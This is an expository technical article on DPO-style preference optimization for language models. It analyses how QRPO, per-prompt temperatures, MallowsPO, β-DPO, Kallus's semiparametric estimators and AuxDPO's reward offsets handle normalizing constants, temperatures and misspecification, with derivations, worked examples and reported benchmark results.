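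$$R_q(x,y) = P_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') \leq r(x,y)\big).$$

If the rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are uniform between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The constant is then the same for all prompts:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

The loss for a single response is $\big(R_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta\log Z_q$ is about 0.77, so the training target is a higher probability for responses above the 77th percentile and a lower probability for the rest.

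QRPO still has to estimate the quantile for each prompt. Matrenok and colleagues estimate it as the share of 1 to 20 reference responses that score no higher than the training response. With one reference response the estimate is always 0 or 1, but its average is the true quantile as long as the training response is not also used as the reference. Under squared loss, mean-zero errors in the target average out across prompts, so the policy can converge to the right limit even with one reference response per prompt. The errors in an estimate of $\log Z(x)$ from a few samples would not average out, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average.

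However, the limit is the optimal policy for the quantile reward, which differs from the optimal policy for the original reward. A prompt whose best response is far better than the others gets the same targets as one whose best response is only slightly better. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the result as approximating a policy that draws $1/\beta + 1$ responses from the reference model and keeps the best, which means 11 responses at $\beta = 0.1$. The method also requires a reward function that can score the reference responses, and a log of users' ratings does not provide one.

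The QRPO paper compares QRPO with REBEL, DPO and SimPO, with 225 models trained using each method. SimPO is a variant of DPO that replaces the implicit reward with a length-normalized one. The first four columns of the table give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and the last gives the share of test cases passed on programming problems.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
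|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO used only one reference response per prompt for the chat models trained on Magpie-Air and three for those trained on UltraFeedback. REBEL is the closest comparison, since both methods fit the same reward model's scores by squared loss. QRPO did better than REBEL in all five settings, but it changes both the reward and how the constant is handled, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. They also leave out DRO, which had no open implementation, so they do not show whether a known constant works better than a learned one.

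## A separate temperature for each prompt

Prompts can also differ in how much annotators agree about them. A prompt constant can't represent this, because it cancels in every comparison, so some methods scale the margin instead. Let $s_x \geq 0$ measure how decisive annotators are on prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(s_x \Delta).$$

The prompt's temperature is $1/s_x$. At a margin of 1, annotators choose the better response 95% of the time if $s_x = 3$ and 62% of the time if $s_x = 0.5$.

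Doubling every reward on a prompt and halving $s_x$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Binary labels therefore identify only the product $s_x\Delta$ (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*). More labels on the same prompt do not separate the two factors. The labels also don't determine the zero level of the reward, but this matters less because the optimal policy depends on the scale of the rewards and not on their level.

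Plain DPO sets $s_x = 1$ for every prompt. If the policy is flexible enough, it converges to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{s_x r/\beta}$, normalized, and so moves furthest from the reference model where annotators agree most. In the earlier example, where the optimal policy chose the better of two responses 88% of the time, DPO would converge to 98% if $s_x = 2$ and 73% if $s_x = 0.5$. This departure from 88% is an error only if $s_x$ describes the annotators' noise. If they agree because one response really is much better, $s_x r$ is the right reward, and we cannot tell from the labels alone which case holds.

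### Why conditioning does not remove the temperature

Suppose annotators make $K$ comparisons on one prompt, with margins $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$, and let $u_k = 1$ if the first response wins comparison $k$. The likelihood is

$$\frac{\exp\big(s_x \sum_k u_k \Delta_k\big)}{\prod_k \big(1 + \exp(s_x \Delta_k)\big)}.$$

Conditioning on $\sum_k u_k\Delta_k$ would remove $s_x$. For a prompt constant, the corresponding statistic was the number of approvals, which can be counted directly from the data. But $\sum_k u_k\Delta_k$ depends on the margins, and therefore on $\theta$, so each candidate $\theta$ would require conditioning on a different event.

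Conditioning on the statistic also usually leaves no information about the margins. Two sets of labels share a value of the statistic only if some of the margins add and subtract to exactly zero, and then both sets are equally likely. With three responses, for example, $\Delta_{12} + \Delta_{23} = \Delta_{13}$ whatever the rewards are, so the cycle in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$ is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. Comparing their frequencies tests the Bradley-Terry model but gives no information about the margins. The logistic curve made conditioning work for prompt constants, but it does not help here.

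### With one comparison per prompt, only the order matters

Suppose developers fit a free $s_x$ to each prompt, and each prompt has one comparison. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's margin for the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s_x\Delta})$, and the best $s_x$ depends only on the sign of $\Delta$.

- If the policy agrees with the label ($\Delta > 0$), raising $s_x$ without limit brings the loss to 0.
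- If the policy disagrees ($\Delta < 0$), any positive $s_x$ makes the loss worse, so the best value is $s_x = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$.
- If $\Delta = 0$, the loss is $\log 2$ for every $s_x$.

The profiled loss is $\log 2$ times the number of comparisons on which the policy fails to favor the chosen response, so profiling has turned the logistic loss into a scaled zero-one loss. Minimizing it gives the maximum score estimator, which the econometrician Charles Manski introduced in 1975. This estimator picks the parameters that correctly predict the most choices. The restriction to $s_x \geq 0$ is essential because a negative $s_x$ could fit any label the policy predicted incorrectly, and the profiled loss would be zero almost everywhere.

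Minimizing the expected zero-one loss ranks the two responses correctly. If annotators prefer $y_1$ with probability $p > \tfrac12$, the expected loss is $(1-p)\log 2$ when the policy also favors $y_1$ and $p \log 2$, which is larger, when it favors $y_2$. This holds for any positive values of $s_x$ and doesn't require logistic noise. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) explains that Manski's model requires only that the noise have a median of zero for every prompt and pair, so that the better response wins more than half the time.

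Manski proved consistency for rewards that are linear in known features, provided the features vary enough and at least one is continuous with an unbounded range. The estimated coefficients then converge to their true values up to a common scale. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard showed in 1990 that the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. Joel Horowitz's smoothed version of the estimator, from 1992, converges faster if the probabilities vary smoothly.

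The zero-one loss depends only on the sign of a margin, not its size. A linear reward can recover relative sizes from the signs of many different pairs, because a few coefficients determine all of them. A much more flexible model, such as a language model, can often change the size of a margin without changing its sign. Kallus concludes that identification up to scale is doubtful for anything much more complex than a linear reward. DPO needs the sizes to set the policy's probabilities. In the example above, a policy that chooses the better response 51% of the time has the same zero-one loss as one that chooses it 99.9% of the time.

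Joint gradient training would still settle on some margin size, but that size would depend partly on the learning rates. Consider a single comparison whose margin $\Delta$ can move freely. If the temperature parameter $s$ learns at rate $a$ and $\Delta$ at rate $b$, their gradients imply that $s^2/a - \Delta^2/b$ stays constant during training. Suppose training starts at $s = 1$ and $\Delta = 0$ and stops when $s\Delta = 5$. The margin is then 5 if $s$ is frozen, 2.1 if the two rates are equal, and 0.7 if $s$ learns 100 times faster than $\Delta$.

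Several comparisons on the same prompt would restore some information about relative margins. If the policy agrees with one label and disagrees with another, the profiled loss depends on the ratio of the two margins. But multiplying all the prompt's margins by the same positive number never changes the profiled loss.

### Bounds and penalties on free temperatures

Bounding $s_x$ makes the size of the margin matter again, but the estimate converges to the wrong size. Suppose $s_x$ can range from $\tfrac12$ to 2, its true value is 1, and every prompt has one comparison with the same true preference $p > \tfrac12$. The fitted value is 2 whenever the policy agrees with the label and $\tfrac12$ whenever it disagrees. The expected loss is then

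$$p\log\big(1 + e^{-2\hat\Delta}\big) + (1-p)\log\big(1 + e^{\hat\Delta/2}\big)$$

for $\hat\Delta > 0$. Minimizing it numerically turns a true preference of 60% into 74%, 75% into 80%, and 90% into 87%. Even an exact tie becomes a 70% preference for one response or the other. The errors are smaller than with unbounded temperatures but remain however many prompts there are.

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* does fit one free scale $\tau_i$ to each comparison, but also multiplies the loss by it:

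$$\tau_i \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta_i/\tau_i}\big) + \rho\,\tau_i, \qquad \tau_0 \leq \tau_i \leq \tau_{\max}.$$

The multiplier reverses the usual role of a temperature, so clear preferences get a large $\tau_i$ and ambiguous ones a small $\tau_i$. The paper proves that the fitted margin for a pair with true preference $p$ is $\tau^*\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $\tau^*$ is $\tau_{\max}$ if annotator agreement is above a threshold set by $\rho$, and $\tau_0$ if it is below. With $\tau_0 = 0.1$ and $\tau_{\max} = 5$, the values the paper uses to plot its loss, and an assumed threshold of 80%, preferences of 75% and 85% give margins of 0.11 and 8.7. The second margin is 79 times the first, although under the Bradley-Terry model it should be only 1.6 times as large.

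The distortion is deliberate because the method aims for a more flexible reward, not a calibrated one. In a simulated walking task called Ant, the method raised the policy's return from 2,918 to 3,177, while the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at about 85.5%. About 60% of the scales reached the upper bound and 10% reached the lower bound. On a summarization dataset, the learned scales rose with the annotators' own confidence scores, so they contain information about preference strength. This supports using the scales to tell clear preferences from ambiguous ones, but it doesn't support treating the fitted margins as estimates of the true margins.

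### Computing the temperature from the prompt

MallowsPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, avoids fitting a temperature by calculating one before training. It starts from Colin Mallows's 1957 model of rankings, in which the probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance from a central ranking. A dispersion index $\phi(x)$ between 0 and 1 controls how quickly it falls. The loss for one version is

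$$-\log \sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\,\Delta_\theta\big),$$

so $-2\log\phi(x)$ plays the part of $s_x$. It is large when almost everyone agrees, falls to zero as $\phi(x)$ approaches 1, and gives ordinary DPO when it equals 1.

Chen and colleagues estimate this factor from the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, averaged over the two responses and divided by its maximum. They take the negative logarithm and rescale it to average 1 over the dataset. A prompt such as "What is the capital of Kentucky?" gets a high value, while "How do you get over a fear?" gets a low one. Because the calculation also uses the responses, two response pairs for the same prompt can get different values.

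With the factor fixed at $\hat s_x$, the loss has no incidental parameters, and its limit is easy to find. The predicted probability matches the true one when $\hat s_x \hat\Delta = s_x \Delta$, so

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{s_x}{\hat s_x}\,\Delta.$$

The estimated margins are therefore right, up to an overall scale that $\beta$ can absorb, only if $\hat s_x$ is proportional to $s_x$. If annotators were equally decisive on every prompt but the index ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, a true preference of 75% would be estimated as anything from 80% to 71%. Chen and colleagues show that the index tracks the true dispersion in data simulated from a Mallows model. But a language model's entropy also depends on how many ways there are to word an answer. A request for a poem, for example, has many possible answers even if annotators agree about which of two poems is better.

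On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred responses from a model trained with this loss to responses from a DPO model 57.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50.7% at $\beta = 0.5$. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.6% to 43.1%, a gain of less than one standard deviation across random seeds. Adding the index to SimPO gave a larger gain, from 50.0% to 51.9%. Chen and colleagues leave open why the index helps and how to approximate it more accurately.

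### Setting β from the margin

Changing $\beta$ in the loss for one prompt has the same effect as changing its temperature. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set it from the policy's current margin $M_i$ for the chosen response over the rejected one, calculated with a baseline value $\beta_0$:

$$\beta_i = \big[1 + \alpha(M_i - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $M_0$ is a running average of the margins. The aim is to make larger updates on close pairs and smaller ones on easy pairs, where a large update might overfit.

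This rule does not give a consistent estimate. Substituting $\beta_i$ into the DPO loss gives $-\log\sigma\big(M_i + \alpha M_i(M_i - M_0)\big)$. For a fixed $M_0$ and positive $\alpha$, the squared term dominates when $|M_i|$ is large, so the loss approaches zero for a policy that is extremely confident in either direction, including the wrong one. Treating $\beta_i$ as a constant when computing the gradient does not fix this, because $\beta_i$ is negative once $M_i$ falls below $M_0 - 1/\alpha$, and training then pushes the policy further from the label.

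Wu and colleagues found the per-comparison rule unstable and recommend using one $\beta$ for each batch, based on the batch's average margin. They tested both rules on mixtures of ordinary pairs and easy ones, in which a small model had written the rejected response. With 10% easy pairs, plain DPO won 50.2% of comparisons against the dataset's chosen responses, the per-comparison rule 49.2%, and the batch rule 57.7%. With 40% easy pairs, the win rates were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%, respectively.

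The batch rule is much closer to consistent, because one label has little effect on the average margin. In large random batches the average stays near $M_0$, so $\beta$ stays near $\beta_0$ and the limit is the same as for plain DPO. For the same reason, the rule can't correct for differences between prompts that share a batch.

The full β-DPO method also filters each batch, favoring comparisons whose $M_i$ is close to $M_0$. This selection depends on the label, because when $M_0$ is positive, a comparison is more likely to be kept if its label agrees with the policy. Wu and colleagues weight comparisons by a normal density with standard deviation $\omega$. If the chance of keeping a comparison were proportional to that density, filtering would add $2\hat\Delta M_0/\omega^2$ to the log-odds of the kept labels. With $M_0 = 0.1$ and $\omega = 1$, margins would settle 25% too high. The actual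 effect is weaker because the method keeps 80% of each batch.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticizes β-DPO for allowing negative $\beta$ and instead takes the margin $h$ from a separately trained reward model. Rho weights each pair's DPO loss by $\sigma(ch)/\sigma(h)$, where $c$ is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for those with margins above a threshold. If $h$ is below minus the threshold, which suggests a wrong label, the weight is 1.

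If the reward model is exact, the weights change the effective label frequencies for a close pair from $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta)$ to $\sigma(c\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-c\Delta)$, so the policy's margin converges to $c\Delta$. With $c = 2$, a 60% preference becomes 69%. For easy pairs, the method is meant to shrink the margin, but it shrinks very little because the rare labels for the worse response keep their full weight. With $\Delta = 3$ and $c = 0.5$, the margin converges to 2.85 instead of 1.5. This fits Rho's finding that amplifying the close pairs produced most of the improvement. On Reddit summaries, the method's net win rate was about 5 points better than β-DPO's at standard sampling temperatures and 11.3 points better at a high temperature.

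### Learning the temperature as a shared function

Khorasani and colleagues use annotations of how strongly people prefer one response to the other. Each strength $k$ gets a fixed margin $m_k$, and in their preferred loss the argument of $\sigma$ is $(\Delta_\theta - m_k)/q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the prompt's temperature. They prove that such scores, if known exactly, would determine $q(x)$ unless the fixed margins are differences between numbers assigned to the responses.

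Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$, each with a fixed margin of 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves $-1/q(x)$, which determines the temperature. If the third margin were 2, this sum would be zero for every $q(x)$. A single comparison cannot determine the temperature, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses.

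They therefore predict $q(x)$ with a small neural network shared by all prompts. To keep the policy from fitting its own temperatures, they first train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and fit the network to each policy's margins on the remaining fifth. They bound $q(x)$ between $\tfrac12$ and 2, penalize departures from 1, and freeze the network before training the final policy.

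As with DRO's value network, the shared weights are not incidental parameters, but the fitted temperature may still converge to the wrong function. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature can reflect the auxiliary policies' errors as well as annotator noise. They also show that differences in response length alone can change the fitted temperature, which is one reason for their length-normalized version. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this version beat a matched DPO model in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of HelpSteer3 prompts and 65.3% on another, as judged by a reward model. This version combines length normalization, strength margins and learned temperatures, so these results do not isolate the effect of the temperatures.

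### One unknown curve for every prompt

Kallus replaces the logistic curve with an unknown increasing function $\Psi$ and estimates it together with the policy. Let $t_i(\theta)$ be the policy's log-ratio difference between the first and second responses of comparison $i$, and let $z_i = 1$ if the first response wins. The estimator maximizes

$$\max_{\Psi \text{ increasing}} \; \sum_i \Big[z_i \log \Psi\big(t_i(\theta)\big) + (1-z_i)\log\big(1 - \Psi(t_i(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

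over $\theta$. The inner step has an exact solution. Sort the comparisons by $t_i$, and wherever a group has a lower win rate than the group before it, merge the two. The resulting win rates form a staircase, which is the best-fitting increasing curve for that $\theta$.

The shared curve $\Psi$, even with many steps, behaves very differently from a million free temperatures. Suppose the policy assigns nearly the same margin to 100 comparisons, and the first response wins 75 of them. A shared curve has to predict about 75% for each, which gives an average loss of 0.56. Free temperatures would fit the 75 wins perfectly and set the other 25 to even odds, which gives an average loss of 0.17. As data accumulate, more labels inform each part of the shared curve, but each free temperature still has only one.

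The shared curve also preserves information about the relative sizes of the margins. If a second set of margins fits the data equally well, each of its margins must be an increasing function $m$ of the true margin. Since margins add up along a chain of three responses, $m$ must satisfy $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$, and the only increasing functions that do are straight lines through the origin. Cubing every margin, for example, would turn 0.5, 0.5 and 1 into 0.125, 0.125 and 1, which no longer add up. The argument requires at least three possible responses and enough variation in the margins, but not several labels on each prompt.

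Under Kallus's consistency theorem, the error in the implicit reward converges to zero, up to a constant for each prompt and one positive scale for the whole dataset. The main assumptions are that the policy class contains the optimal policy, its margins are bounded and vary continuously, the class is not too complex, and the identification argument applies. The labels cannot determine the scale because $\Psi$ can absorb it. Kallus sets it afterwards by choosing the temperature at which the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model equals a chosen budget. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also assumes an exact optimum, whereas the practical algorithm alternates between fitting the curve and taking gradient steps.

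Kallus also proposes two estimators with proven convergence rates. One estimates the win rate at each margin by local averaging and is designed so that errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy. The other ranks comparisons against one another, so that those the first response wins tend to have higher margins than those it loses.

Kallus tested all three on simulated preferences with ten possible responses, 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 repetitions. The true curve was an average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift, a reward difference of 0.5 gives a 51% preference and a difference of 2 gives 94%. Fitting each pair separately with the logistic curve would make the second difference 78 times the first, when it is actually 4 times. DPO's performance fell as the shift grew. The staircase method's performance hardly changed, but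 it was worse than the other methods when the logistic curve was correct. Local averaging did best throughout.

In a second experiment, Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B on 5,000 prompts, with labels simulated from a reward model. The pattern was similar, but the staircase and local-averaging methods were noisy, and a logistic version of the ranking method was the most stable. The experiment had only four repetitions, and Kallus recommends reading the results qualitatively.

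A shared curve can account for differences in decisiveness between annotators if developers assign annotators to comparisons at random, because the average of $\sigma(s\Delta)$ over annotators is then a single increasing function of $\Delta$. It does not account for differences between prompts if the policy can represent the reward $s_x r$, because that reward fits the data perfectly with a logistic curve. Kallus's method then converges to the same relative margins as plain DPO. If the shape of the curve varies arbitrarily between prompts and pairs, Kallus notes that only the sign of each margin can be learned, as with maximum score estimation.

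## Free reward offsets for each response in AuxDPO

Prompt constants and temperatures allow for differences between prompts or annotators. Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO adds a free offset to each response's reward to compensate for a limit of the policy itself. A reward function can give any score to any response, but a policy with $d$ trainable weights can express only a $d$-dimensional set of implicit rewards. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) explains that DPO's derivation assumes a "tabular" model, in which developers could change the probability of one response without affecting any other. In a real language model, the same weights produce every probability, so the policy cannot express some rewards.

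### What DPO converges to when no policy fits

Let $\Delta^*$ be the true margin of a pair, $\Delta_\theta$ the policy's margin, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ the number of labels on the pair. Gopalan and colleagues prove that with plenty of labels on every pair, DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(\Delta^*)\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big),$$

where the KL divergence is between two coin flips with those probabilities. If some $\theta$ gives every pair its true margin, each term is zero there and the counts do not matter. If no $\theta$ does, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the counts determine the compromise.

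Their example has one prompt, three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that gives each response the same probability. The policy has a single weight:

$$\pi_\theta \propto [\,e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\,].$$

Raising $\theta$ makes $y_1$ more likely and $y_2$ less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ is $2\theta$ and should be −1. The margin of $y_1$ over $y_3$ is $\theta$ and should be 1, and the margin of $y_2$ over $y_3$ is $-\theta$ and should be 2. Matching the first and third margins requires a negative $\theta$, but matching the second requires a positive one.

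Suppose annotators compare $y_1$ with $y_2$ five times, $y_2$ with $y_3$ five times, and $y_1$ with $y_3$ fifty times. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$10\,[\sigma(2\theta) - \sigma(-1)] + 50\,[\sigma(\theta) - \sigma(1)] - 5\,[\sigma(-\theta) - \sigma(2)] = 0,$$

and the solution is $\theta = 0.40$. The policy then chooses $y_1$ 47% of the time and $y_2$, the best response, only 21% of the time. The average reward falls from 1.00 under the reference model to 0.90. With ten comparisons of each pair, $\theta$ is −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17. Multiplying all the counts by a thousand would change neither result.

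Balanced counts do not guarantee an improvement either. If the reference model has $\theta_0 = 2$, it already gives $y_1$ a probability of 87% and $y_2$ only 2%. The same ten comparisons of each pair then lower $\theta$ to 1.57. The average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87 because most of the probability that $y_1$ loses goes to $y_3$, the worst response.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the problem in the reference model instead. They point out that RLHF's optimal policy can still favor the worse response if the reference model favors it strongly enough. For example, if the reference odds are 20 to 1 against the better response, the true margin is 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal odds are still 2.7 to 1 against it. A sufficiently flexible policy trained by DPO converges to the same odds, because the loss is lowest where the implicit margin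 equals the true one. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases, but their objection is really to RLHF's target. Their own method changes that target by adding a constraint, whereas AuxDPO keeps it and is meant to make DPO reach it.

### The policy that RLHF would choose

When no policy expresses the true reward, there is no true $\theta$ in the usual sense, so Gopalan and colleagues take the parameter of interest to be $\theta^*$, the weights that maximize the RLHF objective among the policies the model can represent. This goal is limited because the best policy within such a family may bear little resemblance to the unrestricted optimum, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for rewards that are either 0 or 1. The offsets cannot change that, since developers discard them after training.

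To find $\theta^*$, Gopalan and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is large, so that the policy stays close to the reference model. Write $g(x,y)$ for the gradient of the reference model's log probability of a response with respect to the weights. Near $\theta_0$ the expected reward is approximately linear in $\theta$ and the KL penalty is approximately quadratic. Maximizing the difference gives

$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)\,g(x,y)^\top\big],$$

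where both averages run over prompts and the reference model's own responses.

In the example with a uniform reference model, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0. The average of reward times gradient is $(1 - 2 + 0)/3 = -1/3$, and the average squared gradient is $2/3$, so $\theta^* \approx -1/(2\beta)$, which is −0.50 at $\beta = 1$.

The true reward enters this formula only through its average product with the gradient. Two rewards therefore lead to the same local solution whenever their difference $\delta$ satisfies

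$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,y)\,g(x,y)\big] = 0.$$

Gopalan and colleagues call such rewards equivalent and the set of their differences a null space. In the example, $\delta_1$ must equal $\delta_2$, while $\delta_3$ is free. The one weight can only shift probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so to a first approximation the reward of $y_3$ does not affect the best $\theta$. The fifty comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_3$ mislead DPO because it can fit them only by raising $\theta$.

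Plain DPO would reach the same solution if developers drew both responses in every pair independently from the reference model and the margins were small. The KL divergence between the true and predicted preference distributions is then about $(\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta)^2/8$. Minimizing its average over such pairs is the same as minimizing the within-prompt variance of the true reward minus the implicit reward. This is a least-squares regression of reward on gradient, and its solution is the formula for $\theta^*$ above. DPO therefore needs no offsets in this case, even though no policy fits the reward.

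The paper's general setup assumes that both responses come from the reference model, but the example departs from this, because a uniform model would produce roughly equal counts. With equal counts, DPO stops at −0.43 instead of −0.50 only because margins of 1 and 2 are not small. When $\theta_0 = 2$, equal counts do not match the reference model's probabilities, and DPO lowers $\theta$ although the local RLHF solution raises it to 2.44. Much of the harm thus comes from the choice of pairs. This concern is realistic, since UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 different models, but sampling or reweighting the pairs could therefore remove part of the error without incidental parameters.

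The estimator in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses other kinds of misspecification, and remains consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. AuxDPO assumes the Bradley-Terry preference model holds and is meant to correct for the limits of the trained policy.

### How the offsets recover it

AuxDPO adds $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response and minimizes the DPO loss over $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, subject to the null-space condition. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest at $\theta^*$, up to an error that can be made as small as desired by increasing $\beta$.

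The main steps are short. The policy's implicit rewards and the permitted offsets together can express every reward, so the minimum is a perfect fit to the true preference probabilities. At a perfect fit,

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\,g(x,y)^\top(\theta - \theta_0) + \delta(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the usual prompt constant. Multiplying both sides by $g(x,y)$ and averaging removes $\delta$, by the null-space condition, and $c(x)$, because the gradients for each prompt average to zero under the reference model. What remains is the equation for $\theta^*$. The counts have dropped out, since a perfect fit requires no compromise between pairs.

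In the example, offsets of 1.5 for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 0 for $y_3$ satisfy the condition. With $\theta = -0.5$, the combined rewards are 1, 2 and 0, which equal the true rewards. The table gives results at $\beta = 1$, with the exact RLHF optimum found numerically.

| Method | Comparisons ($y_1y_2$, $y_2y_3$, $y_1y_3$) | $\theta$ | Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
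| Reference model | none | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | either | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Exact RLHF optimum | none | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as RLHF would, because the local approximation is inaccurate at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 10$, the exact optimum is −0.0526 and the approximation gives −0.05, an error of about 5%.

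The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of prompts and responses, with one offset for each response. As the number of labels on each comparison grows, every true margin becomes known. The comparisons must also connect all the responses to a prompt, or the data would not determine some of their relative rewards. Because the number of offsets stays fixed as labels are added, the theorem does not cover incidental parameters. In a preference dataset, each new prompt adds new responses and offsets, a comparison usually has one label, and annotators see almost none of the responses that the model could produce.

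### What the constraint permits in a real dataset

For a dataset of $n$ comparisons, Gopalan and colleagues use $2n$ offsets, one for the chosen and one for the rejected response in each comparison, and replace the null-space condition with a penalty:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\sigma\big(\Delta_i + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i} + \delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\Big\|^2.$$

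Here $g_{w,i}$ and $g_{l,i}$ are the reference gradients for the two responses. The exact constraint is the easiest starting point. It requires the sum inside the penalty to be zero, which gives $d$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. The calculations below treat the implicit reward as linear in $\theta$, as in the theorem.

If $2n \le d$ and the gradients are linearly independent, the only solution sets every offset to zero, so AuxDPO is identical to DPO. This case matters because Gopalan and colleagues say that $n$ is typically much smaller than $d$. Their UltraFeedback release has about 340,000 pairs, which makes 680,000 offsets, and their largest model has 8.03 billion trainable weights.

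In this case, it is also impossible to tell from the training pairs that the policy is too restricted. Because the gradients are independent, for any set of margins on those pairs there is some $\theta$ that produces it, even if that $\theta$ does badly on the responses that annotators did not compare. With one label per comparison, DPO can therefore fit all the labels by making the margins ever larger, so its result depends on when training stops.

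Now suppose there are at least as many comparisons as trainable weights. Let $\eta_i = \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}$ be the amount that the offsets add to margin $i$. The constraint becomes

$$\sum_i \delta_{l,i}\,(g_{w,i} + g_{l,i}) = -\sum_i \eta_i\, g_{w,i}.$$

If the vectors $g_{w,i} + g_{l,i}$ span all $d$ dimensions, then for any choice of the margin offsets $\eta_i$, some values of $\delta_{l,i}$ satisfy this equation. Each $\eta_i$ can therefore be made large enough to fit its label, so the profiled loss is zero at every $\theta$, and $\theta$ is not identified.

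The part of the offset that the two responses in a pair share can cancel any violation of the constraint that the margin offsets cause. Adding the same number to both responses' offsets leaves the loss unchanged. In the theorem, it also leaves the constraint unchanged, because the gradients of all the responses to a prompt average to zero. The gradients of two sampled responses generally do not, so adding the same number to both offsets can change the constraint. Extra labels on the same comparisons would reveal the true margins but would not help determine $\theta$, because some set of offsets would reconcile those margins with any $\theta$.

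A natural repair is to require $\delta_{l,i} = -\delta_{w,i}$, which leaves one free offset per comparison. With many labels on each comparison, and pairs drawn from the reference model, $\theta$ would then converge to the local RLHF solution as prompts accumulate, by the same least-squares argument as before. With one label per comparison, $\theta$ is still not identified. Suppose plain DPO has a finite optimum, with margins $\hat\Delta_i$. The gradient of its loss is zero there, so

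$$\sum_i \sigma(-\hat\Delta_i)\,(g_{w,i} - g_{l,i}) = 0.$$

Setting $\delta_{w,i} = t\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta_i)$ and $\delta_{l,i} = -t\,\sigma(-\hat\Delta_i)$ therefore satisfies the constraint for every $t$. These offsets raise the margin of every chosen response, and the loss approaches zero for any $\theta$ as $t$ grows.

This last argument holds whether $n$ is larger or smaller than $d$. Under the exact constraint, with one label per comparison, AuxDPO fails to identify $\theta$ whenever DPO has a finite optimum. When DPO has no finite optimum, AuxDPO has none either, because $\theta$ alone can still fit every label.

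Repeated responses create a further problem, even for a model with far more weights than comparisons. The 340,000 pairs come from about 256,000 responses, so the average response appears in 2.7 pairs. Gopalan and colleagues index the offsets by dataset row, which gives a response a separate offset each time it appears. The response's gradient is the same each time, so the constraint affects only the sum of its offsets.

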